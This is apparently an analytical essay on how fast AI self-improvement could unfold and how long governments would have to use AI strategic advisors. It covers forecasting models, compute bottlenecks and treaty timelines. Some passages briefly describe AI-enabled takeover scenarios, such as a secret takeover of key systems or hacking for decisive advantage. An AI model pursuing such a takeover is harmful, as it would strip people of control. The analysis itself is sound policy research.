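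The λ value of 1.40 is less conservative about crowding. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's theory has λ at 1 or below because researchers get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months, which would give the minister six more months but is still a short time for a government.

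Chan and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. Companies were rapidly adding chips during the years the data cover, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on more computing power. If so, the true r would be lower in a takeoff without new chips. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, and counting those would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, and that count depends heavily on how the field is defined.

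The equation may also fail when the number of researchers is very large. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles all its factories can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same work end up with one discovery. With a fixed λ, going from ten million AI researchers to twenty million helps as much, in percentage terms, as going from ten to twenty. But if there are limits to how finely people or AI systems can divide a research problem, progress could reach a top speed even while the workforce keeps growing.

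### How much progress might fit into a year

Forethought's forecast begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This raises the company's research labour 900-fold. The equation is almost the same as before, except that research also requires experiments, and the computing power for them stays fixed.

Forethought ran many simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The immediate speed-up in software progress ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. This range is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who estimated that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times. The range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. The last main input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, which Forethought puts at 6 to 16 further tenfold gains. It estimates that about four of these would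 bring AI to human efficiency at learning, but its estimate of the rest involves a good deal of guesswork. In each simulation, r falls as software approaches the limit, so even an explosive takeoff eventually slows down.

Forethought measures progress in years at the recent pace, counting both chips and software. It estimates about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. The chances of the same amounts happening within four months are about 40 and 10 percent. Software has supplied only about half of past progress, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvements at the usual pace.

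Three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and roughly three more between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Forethought also uses a rough conversion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to illustrate six years of progress. A company would go from having 30,000 AIs doing research at the level of top experts to having 30 million, each thinking four times as fast as before. Their lead over the best human experts would be about three times as large as those experts' lead over the median expert. A government that began consulting good AI advisors at the start of such a takeoff might have only a year or two before it faced a company with this workforce.

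Thirty years of progress in one year seems infeasible unless AI discovers a very different way of building AI. Otherwise, software would need to improve by 30 orders of magnitude, far more than Forethought thinks possible. This conclusion conflicts with both predictions that superintelligence will arrive within days and predictions that the loop will slow to a halt almost immediately.

Two of Forethought's assumptions affect its results in opposite directions. It assumes a fixed number of chips, but companies would probably keep adding them, which would make progress faster. It also assumes that nobody pauses to understand new systems, check their safety or consider the legal risks. A company that paused would give everyone else more time.

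### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project forecasts a longer stretch that starts earlier, with an automated coder. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance of getting from there to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 percent chance of doing so in under three. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he gave a median of two years but about a one-in-five chance of more than ten.

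Lifland's percentages are higher than those from the project's model, which gave 26 and 43 percent with his inputs. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in automating the wider economy. The model's three-year figure is the better guide to what software could do by itself, although the model also allows for some growth in computing power.

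The model uses research taste instead of efficiency. Its results depend on how much more a top researcher learns from each experiment than a typical researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves as it becomes more capable, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If only taste improves, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20 percent longer than the last in the median case, but the doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. The chance of a very fast takeoff comes from those simulations.

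In mid-2026 AI Futures Project revised the model towards slower takeoffs. The project had assumed that a better training method improved the company's AI immediately. It now simulates the training run the company needs to produce an AI with the new method, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also set a minimum of six months from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays that the model leaves out.

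However, early results from a test of research taste led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which tends to shorten takeoff. The revised forecasts assume companies move as fast as technically possible, so they don't allow for governments slowing AI down.

### Training takes time

In an August 2026 paper, Ord explains why the training run matters so much. AI improves in steps, but the growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with a slightly better AI immediately starting to make itself slightly better again. Ord compares the steps to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short for people to notice, but in AI research they can last for months.

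Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. AI capability can still grow extremely fast, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time the way it does in the equation when r is above 1. If decisive capability is three generations away and each requires a three-month training run, it will take at least nine months to arrive, whether each generation is twice as good as the last or a hundred times as good.

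Three months is a realistic length for the largest training runs today, and Chan and colleagues note that some take longer. In the thousandfold example with p = 0.5, the last tenfold gain takes about six weeks. If that gain depends on a new three-month training run, it can't happen that quickly, and the formula no longer holds by then.

Explosive growth in the strict sense would require the steps to keep getting shorter without limit. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this might happen. Suppose AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. However many steps there are, they never take more than four years in total. Ord considers it very unlikely that the length of a step can shrink towards zero, because every way of improving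 AI seems to need some minimum amount of time.

That minimum depends on the method. Designing a replacement for today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, while developing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model, such as the instructions and tools it works with, in seconds. Ord thinks the quickest methods would soon stop producing improvements if the model stayed the same. Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way around the delay, but nobody knows how far it can go. If each round of this work took two weeks, three rounds would take six weeks.

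A company can also use better software to shorten training. If its methods become ten times as efficient, it could train a model as good as the current one in nine days instead of 90, or spend the full 90 days on a much better one. The more of the improvement it uses for speed, the less remains for capability. Forethought tested a version of its model that includes this trade-off and found that its broad conclusion still held.

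A long generation time preserves the window only if progress is spread over enough generations. Ord warns that bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from AI of intermediate strength. Suppose one model is too weak to give the minister useful strategic advice, and the next, three months later, is strong enough to dominate every rival. Despite the three months between models, she never has a good advisor before the danger arrives.

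Even a takeoff that never becomes explosive could be too fast for governments. If AI makes research ten times as fast and the pace then stays constant, ten years of progress at the old rate would take one year.

### How far to trust the numbers

Critics say these models make guesses look like measurements. A figure such as 60 percent depends on inputs that somebody chose, often with little data. The blogger titotal made similar criticisms of AI Futures Project's forecasts for *AI 2027*.

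The project's own revisions give the critics some support. In December 2025 it moved its forecast for fully automated coding three to five years later, mostly because it had improved its model, not because of new evidence about AI. The earlier model hadn't properly accounted for ideas getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI would speed up research. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Those dates concern the start of takeoff, but Kokotajlo said he trusted the model even less on how long takeoff would last. After accounting for delays from training runs, AI Futures Project (2026) acknowledged that it might have missed similar delays.

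The forecasters admit most of this. Forethought calls its own model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and applies the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to it. AI Futures Project says only some of its inputs rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. Lifland accepted several of titotal's corrections and changed the model, but rejected the argument that such work has little value. The project argues that people who don't use a model are also guessing, but less openly. With a model, a critic can see each assumption, replace it and find out how much the answer changes. The project also thinks that extending trends with numbers has a better record than intuition alone.

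This is a good defence of building the models, but it doesn't make the percentages reliable. Nobody has observed AI taking over its own development, so nobody can check how well calibrated these forecasts are. The different groups' results also aren't fully independent, because Forethought, Chan and colleagues and Tadepalli all use versions of Jones's equation. If it is wrong for AI, their results could all be wrong in the same direction.

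Ord shows that predictions of explosive growth depend heavily on the choice of equation. Suppose AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Under the standard equation, this looks like the start of a rise to infinite capability. Yet if the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would always remain finite. Measurements over a limited period fit both futures, so choosing between them requires an assumption about how growth continues. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is therefore evidence that AI is speeding up research, but not of how far the process will go.

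The broad conclusions are more reliable than the exact odds. For example, Forethought thinks that, across many reasonable choices of inputs, progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as before and might be ten times as fast. That may be enough for a government to decide how quickly it must be able to act.

### From the length of takeoff to the length of the window

None of these forecasts measures the window directly, because the window may not open or close at their milestones. For ordinary users, it is probably already open, so the whole takeoff would count toward its length. For strategic advice, its length depends largely on what AI can do when full automation begins.

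Suppose the minister's advisor becomes good at strategy six months before AI fully automates the research. Suppose also that automation makes software progress eight times as fast, and that AI becomes decisive after a thousandfold gain. If p is 0.5, the minister's window lasts a little under nine months, most of it before full automation. If p is −0.2, it lasts about 26 months. If the advisor instead becomes good at strategy six months after full automation, and p is 0.5, the minister misses the window by more than three months.

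Subtracting one median date from another to estimate the window's length is also a mistake. In his interview, Lifland's median dates for an automated coder and for top-expert-dominating AI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. These figures differ because some possible dates are decades away and affect the two median dates differently. Someone whose median dates were 2028 for useful strategic advice and 2031 for decisive capability could still think the window would probably last less than two years.

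Finally, a thousandfold gain in efficiency may not improve the judgment of the minister's advisor. Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that even unlimited computing power might not help current methods much in areas where there is no clear way to score an answer. Strategic advice is one of those areas. During a software-driven takeoff, the government might be able to run a thousand times as many copies of its advisor, but their judgment about the treaty might improve only slightly.

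## How long the window lasts when hardware sets the pace

An AI company that gained a million excellent AI researchers overnight but no new chips could run only a fraction of the thousands of experiments they could propose. If the researchers couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones without testing them, most would be left waiting for chips. Progress would then depend on how fast the company got more chips, and a minister would have longer to use her AI advisor before AI capability became decisive.

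Many estimates of a software-driven takeoff leave this problem out. Tadepalli, for example, acknowledges that scarce compute for experiments could hold back AI progress but does not model it. The better extra research labour can make up for a lack of computing power, the less this omission matters.

### More researchers on the same chips

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily more of one input makes up for too little of another. A bakery can't replace missing flour by hiring bakers, so its elasticity is close to zero. A warehouse can move boxes with either more forklifts or more porters, so its elasticity is high. A standard formula applies the idea to AI research:

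research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and both start at 1. Research output means the pace of software progress. Because the weights are equal, 1 percent more of either input initially raises output by about half a percent.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and unlimited labour at most doubles output. At 0.8, ρ is −0.25, and the ceiling is 16 times the starting output. This table shows output as a multiple of where it started, with computing power fixed:

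| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

The elasticity hardly affects the pace when labour increases tenfold, unless the elasticity is very low. But with a thousand times the labour, the pace could be anywhere from twice to more than thirty times as fast as before, depending on the elasticity.

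With a ceiling on research speed, progress also slows after the initial jump, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Take the earlier example in which software efficiency starts out tripling every year and β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. If AI labour takes research straight to the 16-fold ceiling, the first tenfold gain in efficiency takes three months, the second about nine months and the third two and a half years. With a twofold ceiling, the full thousandfold gain would take about 28 years.

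### Is AI research like a factory?

Researchers at Epoch AI used manufacturing as a guide. One study of American factories put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7, low enough for a software-driven takeoff to fizzle out early. Tom Davidson objects to this comparison in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. The economic studies he considers imply that unlimited labour could speed up AI software progress by a factor of 2 to 100. He finds anything below 10 implausible, because so many superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every other part of the process.

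Factory studies also typically compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of only about two, while a takeoff could change it by a factor of thousands. The extra factory workers are no smarter or faster than the old ones, whereas AI researchers could become both. A factory with too many workers may need years to reorganise around them, while fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

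Davidson's most important argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at the same level of AI capability, so the supposedly fixed input grows too. Sceptics reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and those models keep growing. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years and may have partly made up for the decline in experiments.

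Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would let a software-driven takeoff get well under way before scarce compute stopped it. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. He says he wrote the essay quickly and could easily change his mind.

Even with no ceiling, scarce compute can make progress slow down rather than speed up. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that about two thirds of research spending at a leading AI company goes on compute. At an elasticity of 1, a 1 percent increase in labour alone would raise research effort by only a third of a percent, which cuts r, the returns to research effort, to a third. Their estimate of r for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the time for a thousandfold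 gain in efficiency rises from about two years to thirteen. But if Davidson is right that the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as software improves, effective compute grows along with labour and r does not fall.

The history of discoveries is also disputed. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also took the most computing power to find and test. A reader points out in reply that researchers originally found three of the largest advances, including the transformer design behind today's language models, in tiny experiments. Each took roughly an hour on one modern chip, or about a ten-millionth of the computing power used to train a leading model. Both can be right, because a company might discover an idea in a tiny experiment and still need a very large one to find out that it is worth using.

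### One dataset, two opposite answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for leading AI companies. It uses 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

The method assumes that companies spend money sensibly. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more compute per researcher, while a company that can't will keep roughly the same mix. The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to researchers when the ratio of wages to compute prices rises by 1 percent.

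The analysis has two versions. The first counts raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so AI labour could easily replace compute and there would be no ceiling. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would achieve nothing.

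The two versions differ because computing power got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of a unit of computing power halves but a company's next model needs eight times as many units, a full-scale experiment costs four times as much. Suppose the company responds by spending a larger share of its budget on computing. In the first version, this counts as substituting cheaper computing for researchers, while in the second it counts as paying more for something the company can't do without.

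Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, just low enough to imply a ceiling, while the second barely changed.

The data on experiments are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments stayed constant, while Davidson thinks it fell sharply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to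 experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu are co-authors of that paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

If the second version is right, a software-driven explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, but they can already predict some results from very small scales and might get better at it.

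### An experiment that could settle it

AI companies could answer much of this question by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and measuring how much each team improves the software. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the full experiment would be expensive and suggest using AI researchers in place of human ones. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

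Doubling labour would reveal little, though. With equal weights, it raises output by 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, by 39 percent at 0.8 and by 47 percent at 2.58, and no manager can guess the gain precisely enough to tell these cases apart. A useful experiment needs a much larger change in inputs, and cutting compute is cheaper than adding people. A team with 1 percent of its usual compute would keep about 2 percent of its output at an elasticity of 0.5, about 5 percent at 0.8 and about 35 percent at 2.58.

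The company would then have to test the poorer teams' discoveries in a very large model. Otherwise, it would learn only that small budgets can improve small models. Ho and Whitfill note that this step requires enough compute for a leading training run, so very few organisations could do it.

The tools for a small version exist. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that gives an AI researcher a fixed budget for creating data, training models and evaluating them. Researchers can change the budget while holding everything else constant. But such a test measures the AI's skill at using a small budget as well as the importance of compute. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), five AI models had to divide scarce computing power among experiments. GPT-5.4 used little of its budget and was the only one to improve on its starting point, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and did worse. These models are now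 old, and a better AI researcher might have achieved much more with the same chips.

### AI that designs and builds chips

If scarce compute does hold back software, AI could help produce more compute. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two hardware loops that could speed up progress alongside the software loop.

In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines TSMC uses). Better chips make it possible to train and run better AI, which designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, robots mine materials and build and run factories. More factories make more chips, which support better AI and robots.

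Delays are much longer for hardware than for software. Training a leading model takes about three months. Factories can begin making a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about a year to produce as many chips as already exist. A new chip factory takes years to build. Software will probably come first for other reasons too. AI companies have data on their own work, while chip engineers pass much of their knowledge from person to person and have to test their ideas in the physical world.

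The hardware loops are nevertheless more likely than the software loop to accelerate once they start. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. With all three together, they put it at 90 percent, leaving aside regulation and conflict. Doubling all the research ever done on hardware has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Robots that can build robots can double their numbers as long as they have enough materials.

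Even an accelerating hardware loop could leave years for advice. Suppose the world takes three years to double its chip-making capacity, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The first three doublings would take more than seven years. AI might find faster ways to build factories, but those methods would help only once builders adopted them.

Hardware loops would also give more countries some control. Davidson and colleagues expect a purely software-driven explosion to happen in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. If progress needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would probably matter too. If it needed many new factories, China and the Gulf states might play a large part. A company that depends on suppliers in several countries is easier to stop than one that needs only its own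 data centre, and this dependence could delay decisive capability further.

### Limits on chips, power and money

The supply of AI hardware is currently growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

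If software efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows about tenfold annually. A thousandfold gain would then take three years without any acceleration from AI. Davidson and colleagues treat such a gain as roughly equal to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If chip growth fell to 25 percent a year while software efficiency kept tripling, the same gain would take a little over five years. So if a thousandfold increase in effective compute were enough to make AI decisive, a five-year takeoff would require progress to slow from today's pace.

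Politics can delay the construction of new data centres, which need land, electricity and permission from people who live nearby. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, and cancellations over three years total 85 billion dollars. The chip stock has grown rapidly despite these cancellations.

Money may be a more general limit. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but outside investors still pay for most of their spending. If investors lose confidence, companies may have to order fewer chips even while their models are improving. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project put the leading companies' combined revenue at about 20 billion dollars, growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it would reach 100 trillion dollars, close to the size of the world economy, around the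 end of 2031. Spending can't keep growing this fast into the 2030s unless AI makes the economy much larger.

AI could raise incomes, and the extra income would pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but expect it to be slower than the one inside AI companies, where AI speeds up AI research. They also estimate that AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration. For that to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, and the recent figure is about 9 percent. The 9 percent relies on Anthropic engineers' own estimate that Claude made them four times as productive, which is probably too high. But the effect of each point appears to be growing.

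### What the compute-centred models forecast

Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to combine chips, software and automation. It divides AI and hardware research into many tasks that AI gradually takes over. With his original settings, it gave 2040 as the date for artificial general intelligence. Chips and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and AI Futures Project reports that updated versions give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE, a similar model that also includes the wider economy, gives 2034 with its median settings.

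METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only eight parameters. It assumes that computing power for AI research grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and much more slowly after that. In the model, humans do whatever AI can't, so each person can spend ten times as long on every remaining task once AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, and 100 times as long once it can do 99 percent. AI reaches 99 percent during 2032 in the median case, and the model predicts that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

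Chips supply most of that increase. With the model's middle values, a hundredfold rise in research labour makes research less than three times as productive if compute stays the same. METR's forecast therefore includes a strong compute bottleneck, but it still predicts transformative AI within a decade because the supply of compute keeps growing.

All three models are better at predicting when automation arrives than how long the window lasts after that. METR says its model doesn't forecast takeoff, partly because it leaves out the possibility that AI develops superhuman research taste. The model also dates from February 2026, before the evidence that led AI Futures Project's forecasters to expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. The project's model does simulate takeoff. In some of its runs, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and AI reaches superintelligence only after companies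 add more compute.

### When people and organisations set the pace

A different argument for a long window is that society changes slowly even when AI improves quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. They call AI transformative and want major reforms to institutions, but they disagree with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle, a view they attribute to many chief executives of AI companies.

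Narayanan and Kapoor developed the idea earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but needed people to build and adopt them. An electric motor was of limited use to a factory until its owner rearranged the machines.

This is a strong argument against expecting AI to remake the economy within months. It is also a reason to doubt that anyone could quickly outgrow every rival or replace an army with machines.

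The argument is much weaker for a cyber attack or a secret takeover of a few key systems. An attacker with a small, willing organisation can use new AI at once, while hospitals and ministries take months to repair their software. This delay may bring decisive capability closer, because defences fall further behind. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a possible "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms with little effect on economic output. The window could then close early even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change in society.

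### Why a long wait isn't necessarily safe

"Slow" can mean two things. Automated researchers might arrive soon and then make slow progress because chips are scarce. Or they might arrive late, perhaps because AI lacks some important ability, while companies keep building data centres. In the second case, computing power accumulates during the wait, which can make the eventual takeoff faster.

Chan and colleagues give a way to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce, in a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human AI researcher a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. If equally capable AI researchers that needed the same computing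 power arrived three years later, and the company's computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year, it could run about 700 million of them.

The company would also have 36 times as much computing power for experiments. In the two-input formula, multiplying both inputs by 36 multiplies research output by 36, whatever the elasticity. The bottleneck that would have protected the minister in an early takeoff would therefore be much weaker. This reasoning fails if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, because a company whose models and chips both grow 36-fold can run no more full-scale experiments than before.

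METR's simulations show the same pattern. Each human or AI researcher has much less computing power than today if AI research becomes almost fully automated around 2030, but about as much as today if that happens around 2035.

AI companies may already have surplus computing power that better AI could exploit. A reader who replied to Davidson's essay estimates that computing power for AI experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while the labour devoted to leading AI research has grown by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, labour may now be the scarcer of the two, and adding much more of it could speed up progress more than a hundredfold. Companies can also move chips between uses quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

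Algorithmic improvements could also accumulate before there is enough hardware to benefit fully from them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much algorithmic progress mainly benefits very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose automated researchers have raised A to 100 while T is only 10. Capability is 10 × 10, or 100. If new data centres then raise T tenfold to 100, capability rises a hundredfold to 10,000. A minister could watch AI improve slowly for years and then have very little time to act once the new data centres opened.

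A long wait would still give people more years of everyday AI advice and give developers longer to build advisors with good strategic judgment. But if those advisors depend on the same breakthrough that starts the takeoff, the wait does not lengthen the strategic window. A deliberate slowdown carries a similar risk if companies keep adding chips during it.

### The two regimes side by side

Suppose that, as of December 2026, automated coders are 18 months away, and that after they arrive, a software-driven takeoff would last one year and a hardware-bottlenecked takeoff five. These numbers are illustrative but plausible. Automated coders would arrive in mid-2028, when Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will complete research projects that take people months. Lifland's takeoff forecasts allow for both lengths.

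If AI becomes decisive only at the end of takeoff and advice is useful now, the window lasts 30 months in the fast case and 78 in the slow one. If advice becomes useful only when automated coders arrive, it lasts 12 or 60 months. The table adds later dates for useful advice, along with cases where AI becomes decisive halfway through takeoff. All windows are in months:

| When advice becomes useful | 1-year takeoff, decisive at the end | 1-year takeoff, decisive halfway | 5-year takeoff, decisive at the end | 5-year takeoff, decisive halfway |
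|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30 | 24 | 78 | 48 |
| When automated coders arrive | 12 | 6 | 60 | 30 |
| 6 months after automated coders | 6 | 0 | 54 | 24 |
| 18 months after automated coders | −6 | −12 | 42 | 12 |

Takeoff speed matters most when AI advice becomes useful late. A five-year takeoff makes the window 2.6 times as long as a one-year takeoff does if advice is already useful, and five times as long if advice becomes useful only with automated coders. Eighteen months after automated coders arrive, the five-year takeoff still leaves one to three and a half years for advice, while in the one-year takeoff the window has already closed.

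The arrival date of automated coders affects only the first row. If they arrive in six months instead of 18, as some recent forecasts suggest is possible, the windows for advice that is already useful shrink to 18 and 66 months when AI becomes decisive at the end of takeoff. If they arrive in three years, those windows grow to 48 and 96 months. The windows for advice that becomes useful with automated coders stay at 12 and 60 months.

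The wait and the takeoff are independent in those changes, but a longer wait could shorten the takeoff by letting more computing power accumulate. Suppose automated coders take 42 months to arrive and the computing power built up by then shortens takeoff to six months. The window is then 48 months for advice that is useful now, but only six for advice that arrives with automated coders. If automated coders instead arrive in six months and chip shortages stretch takeoff to five years, the windows are 66 and 60 months. An early, slow takeoff would therefore leave far more time for strategic advice than a late, sudden one.

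A takeoff can also start fast and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen if AI improves only some of the algorithms a company depends on. If two processes each use half of a company's computing power and AI cuts what one of them needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. After that, progress depends on the other process or on more chips. Suppose that such a burst lasts six months, that it leaves AI overwhelmingly good at hacking, and that hacking alone is enough for a decisive advantage. If good strategic advice had arrived at the same time as automated coders, the minister would have six months to use it, even if chip shortages kept superintelligence another four and a half years away.

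## How much of the window can be used

Six months with a good strategic advisor wouldn't give the minister six months of better decisions. Her ministry would need time to buy the system, clear it for secret documents and learn when to trust it. Any treaty she then proposed would have to be in force before somebody could dominate everyone else. Usable time is what remains of the window after these delays:

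usable time = length of the window − time to adopt advisors − time to decide and act

Suppose the window lasts 12 months and a ministry takes six of them to adopt AI advisors. A treaty that then takes 12 months to negotiate comes six months too late. An emergency order that takes two months to prepare and enforce leaves four months for the minister to work out with her advisor what to order.

If the delays stay the same, lengthening the window increases the usable time by a larger proportion. Doubling the window to 24 months quadruples the usable time for the order, from four months to 16, and leaves the treaty six months to spare.

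The formula is a little too pessimistic, because governments can start negotiating before they have adopted advisors. If talks begin on the day the window opens, a 12-month treaty is ready just in time, and the negotiators have AI advice for the last six months. But governments usually decide what to negotiate about in the early months, when good strategic advice would probably help most.

### How long governments take

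New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was fairly quick for a major arms-control treaty. According to the US Department of Defense, formal talks began in April 2009, the presidents signed the treaty in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. The two countries then had seven years to meet the limits.

The European Union's AI Act took longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*, and it entered into force in August 2024. Companies originally had until August 2026 to meet its rules for high-risk AI systems. The EU has since moved this deadline to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The later deadline is more than seven years after the proposal.

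Even the law that postponed the deadlines took eight months from proposal to entry into force. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the EU's Parliament and Council adopted it in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

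Emergency decrees can be far quicker. Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States in March 1933, two days after he became president.

| Decision | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty | Talks begin, May 1955 | Kennedy signs the ratified treaty, October 1963 | 8 years 5 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
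| New START | Formal talks begin, April 2009 | In force, February 2011 | 1 year 9 months |
| Law postponing AI Act deadlines | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
| US bank closure | Roosevelt takes office, 4 March 1933 | Proclamation, 6 March 1933 | 2 days |

If adopting the advisors takes six months, a treaty as slow as New START needs a window of at least 27 months. In the earlier examples with a one-year takeoff, only advice that is already useful had a window that long, and strategic advice isn't useful yet. The treaty also has to work once it is in force, and a slowdown agreement may restrain nobody if inspectors can't yet see what happens inside data centres.

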